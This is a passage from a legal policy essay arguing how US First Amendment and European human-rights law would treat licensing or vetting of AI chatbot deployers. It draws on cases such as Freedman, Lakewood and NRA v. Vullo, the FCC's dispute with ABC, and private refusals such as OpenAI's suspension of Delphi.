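The leading case on licensing procedures is the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway for not asking. The court overturned the conviction. It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it required three safeguards:

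1. The censor has to prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. The cinema does not have to prove the opposite.
2. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any ban in the meantime must be as brief as possible.
3. A court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's scheme had none of these. The state's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, so they were often wrong. But in the one reported case that gave the timing, the film's owner had needed six months to win on appeal, and few cinemas would have fought that long over one film.

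In 1968 the Supreme Court also rejected a film-licensing procedure that took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, often takes more than twice as long to vet an ordinary lender. An American state that took that long to approve what a chatbot could say would almost certainly lose in court.

The other problem is how much discretion the vetter has. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but could attach any conditions "deemed necessary and reasonable". A publisher that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its criticism, even if the mayor never refuses anybody. According to the legal archive Oyez, cities could still license the racks,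 but only under rules that limited officials' discretion.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the British "fit and proper" test, which relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. An American assessor with the same discretion could reject the campaign group for its politics and record the reason as doubtful character.

A bad record might not be enough either. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reviewed an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper for publishing scandalous attacks on officials. The court held that the people attacked could sue over each article, but the state could not use past articles to stop future issues. A fitness test relies on roughly the inference the court rejected, at least where the past misconduct consisted of speech.

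Judges have been more lenient when officials check an applicant's general qualifications rather than the content. In a 1990 case about Dallas's licences for sex shops and similar businesses, the Supreme Court's lead opinion still required a quick decision and quick access to a court, but did not make the city go to court to defend each refusal. A state that asked the homework-tutor firm for an insurance policy and the name of a responsible director would therefore have a much better chance in court than one that wanted to approve its system prompt. Reading the prompt and testing the tutor in long conversations would be harder to defend, but would reveal far more about its safety.

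### Broadcasters and investment advisers

American broadcasters need licences because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants to broadcast, a reason that may not apply to chatbot makers. The Supreme Court relied on this scarcity in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it upheld a rule that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked. It reasoned that since the government had to choose who could broadcast, it could require those it chose to serve the public.

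The court refused to extend this to other media. In 1974 it unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, and in 1997 it held that the internet had no comparable shortage. AI tutors don't compete for frequencies. Frontier models are scarce in a different sense, since only a few companies can afford to train one. But most American cities had few newspapers in 1974, and the court did not accept that as a reason to control the press.

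Licensing of professional advice is a closer comparison. Christopher Lowe was an American investment adviser whose convictions included stealing from a bank and misusing a client's money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cancelled his registration in 1981, much as a regulator that judges whether people are fit to do business would, but Lowe went on publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let him continue. It found that the law requiring advisers to register exempted genuine publications, which give every subscriber the same advice, so it did not have to decide whether the Constitution protected him.

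Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have decided that question. He thought a state could license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for the client, but not someone who offers opinions to the public.

A customised chatbot has features of both White's adviser and the newsletter. The tutoring chatbot chooses each exercise based on the child's mistakes, as a private teacher would, but nobody at the firm has met the child. A counselling app that remembers a user's troubles for months is probably closer to the adviser, and a chatbot that explains a church's doctrine is closer to the newsletter.

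In 2018 the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, although it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A state could therefore make a reasonable case for licensing AI products that act as doctors or therapists, but it would struggle to justify licensing every chatbot that gives advice.

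### Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech

These precedents help a deployer only if a court accepts that its chatbot's output is speech, either the chatbot's own or the deployer's. The first important ruling came in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. According to *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the company asked the court to dismiss the case and compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

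In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the First Amendment website of MTSU, a university in Tennessee. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced. This right may matter more for vetting, because a state that refused the church a licence would also be keeping its chatbot from people who wanted to use it.

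*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the American free-speech group FIRE, described the judge's First Amendment analysis as cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argued that she was wrong. An appeals court might have resolved the question, but the parties settled the lawsuit in January 2026, leaving only a trial judge's provisional view, which doesn't bind other courts.

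Later cases have not settled whether a chatbot's output has First Amendment protection, and by early December 2026 no American appeals court appeared to have decided the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She is contesting that defence. In July 2026 Google failed to get a lawsuit dismissed in which the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over false statements its AI made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's case does little to settle the question, because people can sue over speech that is defamatory.

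Commentators are also divided. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers an AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. One can agree with both, since a judge could let a bereaved mother sue a chatbot company and still strike down a law requiring it to ask permission before launching.

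A deployer can also argue, more simply, that it is using the model to deliver its own message. Whether or not the model's sentences are protected speech, people at the campaign group wrote the system prompt and chose the case to make. A court might protect that use of a model even if it did not protect a general chatbot with no particular message.

### The Federal Communications Commission and ABC

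Officials can influence speech without refusing a licence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to drop it because it supported gun rights, and of offering to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce a company into silencing a group that they may not silence directly.

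The same rule would cover an official who threatened OpenAI with an investigation unless it dropped the airport campaigners. But the campaigners would have to find out about the threat and prove it, and they might still get no damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

The FCC's dispute with the television network ABC shows how this works when the official also controls a licence. In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, made remarks about the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called them a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", according to the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group. He said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that if companies did not act on Kimmel there would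 be more work for the FCC. ABC took the show off the air that day and brought it back about a week later.

In April 2026 Kimmel joked about President Trump and his wife, and Trump called for ABC to fire him. A day later the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply for new licences within thirty days. Their existing licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. The FCC had not used its power to demand early applications in more than half a century, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

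The FCC gave a different reason, which was that it was investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, amounted to unlawful discrimination. MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal* reported that the agency told the court an injunction would "hobble" this work. Regulators sometimes have two reasons for an investigation, and a licence holder should not be immune from investigation because it has critics. But Carr also planned to consider whether the stations had served "the public interest". According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), he reads this vague standard as ruling out programmes he thinks are biased against the president.

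On 16 July ABC decided not to broadcast Trump's evening address live. During the speech he said the network should lose its licences for this, and Carr later said the FCC would take the decision into account. ABC says that it considered the risk of retaliation and then streamed the address on its online news channel, which it would not ordinarily have done. ABC had an interest in saying this because it was trying to win a lawsuit. If it is true, the FCC changed what ABC showed without holding a hearing or revoking a licence.

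ABC and Disney sued in August. On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences and wrote that "this is not a close case", according to Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*. She found that ABC could probably show illegal retaliation, but refused to forbid all future threats because ABC had not specified what they might be. Her order is preliminary. Butts (2026), in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, reported that the FCC called the order wrong on the facts and the law, and that its chairman, Carr, said the commission would appeal.

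Carr defended himself with a version of the *Red Lion* argument. In an interview carried by DailyFoxNews, he said broadcasters must serve the public interest, "which puts them in a different position than a cable provider ..." (*FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC*, 2026). The law does give him more power over ABC than over a newspaper, which is a reason to hesitate before giving an official similar power over chatbots.

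A fitness licence for deployers might be even easier to abuse than a broadcast licence. The FCC had to wait for Kimmel to tell a joke, but anyone can question a chatbot about the president until it gives an insulting answer, so an official could find an excuse to reopen a licence within hours. ABC had a rich parent company and well-known lawyers, and it still spent almost seven months under threat before a judge intervened. A five-person firm in that position would probably rewrite its system prompt and hope the official lost interest.

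### European human rights law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers Britain and most of Europe, protects free expression but adds that states may require "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". A European government therefore doesn't need to show that frequencies are scarce before requiring television channels to hold a licence. Ofcom could revoke RT's licence in three weeks partly because British law takes this position.

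The permission covers only restrictions that have a clear legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim such as public safety or the protection of other people's rights, and go no further than is necessary in a democratic society. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights held that Austria had violated Article 10 by keeping a public monopoly on broadcasting when it could have licensed private stations instead.

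Chatbots are not on the Article 10 list, which dates from 1950. A government that licensed them would have to meet the ordinary conditions, and judges would weigh the reasons for each restriction. They might well accept a licence for AI toys, since the court gives governments considerable discretion to protect children, but a licence for political chatbots would be much harder to justify.

A 2000 EU directive also bars member countries from requiring a business to get permission to operate merely because it is online. A country can still require a doctor who works online to hold a medical licence, because doctors who see patients in person need one too. But it probably could not create a fitness test just for online AI services unless the EU changed the law.

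### When a company refuses to serve a speaker

Private companies make similar decisions with far fewer restrictions. In January 2024 a start-up called Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A political group that supported Phillips had paid for the bot, which told voters it was not the real candidate. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary, saying its rules banned political campaigning and imitating a person without consent. Delphi then took the bot down.

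Shortly before people voted, OpenAI stopped a group from using its technology to run a bot that argued for a candidate. It had sensible reasons. Voters might have mistaken the bot's fabrications for the candidate's promises, and a ban on all campaigning at least treats every candidate alike. But no court reviewed the decision, and an American election official who gave the same order would have been in serious legal trouble.

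Sometimes it is unclear who made the decision to restrict content. In July 2025 an Australian group, Collective Shout, campaigned for payment companies to stop handling sales of games that depicted rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed hundreds of titles and told developers not to publish anything that might break its payment companies' rules. Itch.io, a smaller shop, hid all its adult games from search while it checked them, including many games that nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had passed on Mastercard's rule against damaging its brand.

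Developers could not appeal to a company that denied making any decision. A deployer that buys a model through a reseller and a cloud company could face the same problem. Each company could blame the next one's policy, and the most cautious would in effect set the rules for everyone.

A similar argument arose over British banks in 2023, after Coutts closed the account of Nigel Farage, a prominent campaigner for Brexit. Farage used data protection law to get the bank's file on him, which showed that staff had discussed whether his views fitted the bank's values. Coutts' owner, NatWest, hired a law firm, which concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly for commercial reasons, although his views had played some part.

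It is unclear how common such closures are. The FCA asked other banks and payment firms, and none reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's politics. This is weak evidence, because the firms were reporting on themselves and few would admit to such a motive. In August 2025, President Trump ordered US regulators to stop encouraging banks to drop customers over "reputation risk" and to look for accounts previously closed for political reasons.

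Farage learned the reasons only because he could demand the file. Only individuals have that right. If OpenAI refused the airport campaigners' association, the association's officers could demand data about themselves, but the association could not demand its own file.

### The cost to anonymous publishers

Even fair vetting requires applicants to identify themselves, and some have good reasons not to. For example, a Belarusian exile might want to build a chatbot that explains banned news to readers in Belarus. An identity check like OpenAI's requires a physical government ID, but Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023. An exile whose passport has expired might fail the check, even though a fraudster with a valid passport would pass it.

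Handing over an identity document also creates a record that somebody can steal or a court can demand. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had got into a contractor's system and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. Such a leak is a nuisance for most people, but it could lead to an exile's relatives being imprisoned.

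American courts have protected anonymous speakers for decades. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In 2002 it struck down a village's rule requiring a permit from the mayor's office to promote a cause door to door, partly because applicants had to give up their anonymity. A state that made every chatbot maker register its name would face the same objection.

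The court has lately been more tolerant of some checks, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. That law aims to keep children from material that states may already deny them, so the ruling gives little support to a rule that would make political publishers identify themselves. It might, however, help a state that wanted checks on AI products for children.

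A provider can reduce the danger to the exile without dropping the identity check. An independent organisation could inspect the exile's papers, tell the provider only that a real person had passed, and delete the copies. A human-rights group could vouch for someone whose passport had expired. These measures would make it harder for police to trace a malicious deployer, though, and tracing is much of the point of an identity check. The exile could also run an open-weight model on a private computer without going through a provider, but the chatbot would be less capable.

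### Replies to the objection

Supporters of vetting say they want to regulate conduct and unsafe products, not opinions. People don't think a safety inspector restricts a toymaker's free speech by checking that a bear's eyes will not come off. This comparison suits checks on a tool that sends emails to parents or on how an AI tutor stores children's data. It is weaker when the words themselves are the danger, because an inspector who tests whether the bear talks about sex is judging what it says, even if everyone agrees with the verdict.

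American courts are strict about limits on speech, even when the audience is children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and held that states have no general power to shield children from ideas. Courts would therefore probably strike down a rule against "unhealthy" ideas, though they would probably uphold one against sexual conversations, because states can keep sexually explicit material from children.

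Companies also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticised a federal court in San Jose for protecting platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. If blocking is protected, a provider has a constitutional argument for refusing a deployer whose message it finds repugnant. That argument might not succeed, because a company that sells API access to a million businesses seems less like an editor than a newspaper does.

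This reply supports vetting by providers, but it makes one remedy for unfair vetting harder to adopt. A law forcing OpenAI to serve every firm that holds a public certificate might violate OpenAI's rights if a firm's chatbot promoted views OpenAI did not want to help spread.

Narrow criteria are a more useful answer. An examiner who may consider only fraud convictions, insurance and a child-safety test has little room to punish a firm for its politics, and a quick appeal would expose most attempts. But the FCC also had a published ground for its review of ABC, and the judge still thought that ground was probably a pretext. The criteria therefore also need to limit when an examiner can reopen a case. For example, a regulator might have to persuade a court that there is new evidence of harm before reviewing a licence early.

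### The forms of vetting that survive best

Checks on access to dangerous capabilities raise fairly few concerns about free expression. A security team that wants a model to break into a server is asking for a tool, and its political opinions are irrelevant to the decision. The companies run these schemes themselves, so the First Amendment does not restrict them unless government officials are responsible for the choice of customers. A refused applicant can still use the ordinary model to say whatever it likes.

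Compulsory government vetting would be less certain to survive a legal challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged American rules that required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999 that the rules were a prior restraint, citing both *Freedman* and *Lakewood*. The court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the opinion never became a precedent. Other judges have given code less protection when a law targets what the code does rather than what it expresses. A government that restricted a hacking model would therefore have a decent case, but it would be wise to publish its criteria and allow a prompt appeal. The US administration did neither when it decided in June 2026 who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.

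A requirement for products aimed at young children could also survive if it covered only things an examiner can check without judging opinions: a named director, insurance, secure storage of children's data, and tests for sexual content and dangerous instructions. It would apply to the tutor firm but not to the church or the airport campaigners. Borderline cases, such as a Bible-story chatbot for six-year-olds, would still cause disputes, and it would help if the examiner had no power to ask which stories the chatbot told.

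An open-ended test of character for every deployer poses the greatest risk to free expression. In the United States, a government that imposed one would probably lose in court, at least for chatbots that express opinions. A provider could lawfully impose the same test, but the campaigners would then depend on the goodwill of a company that does not have to explain its decisions. If other providers used similar tests, the campaigners might find no frontier model to build on. Acting on harmful conduct after launch avoids most of these problems if the rules define harm narrowly. Without that limit, it can still restrict political speech, as when OpenAI suspended Delphi for campaigning for a candidate.
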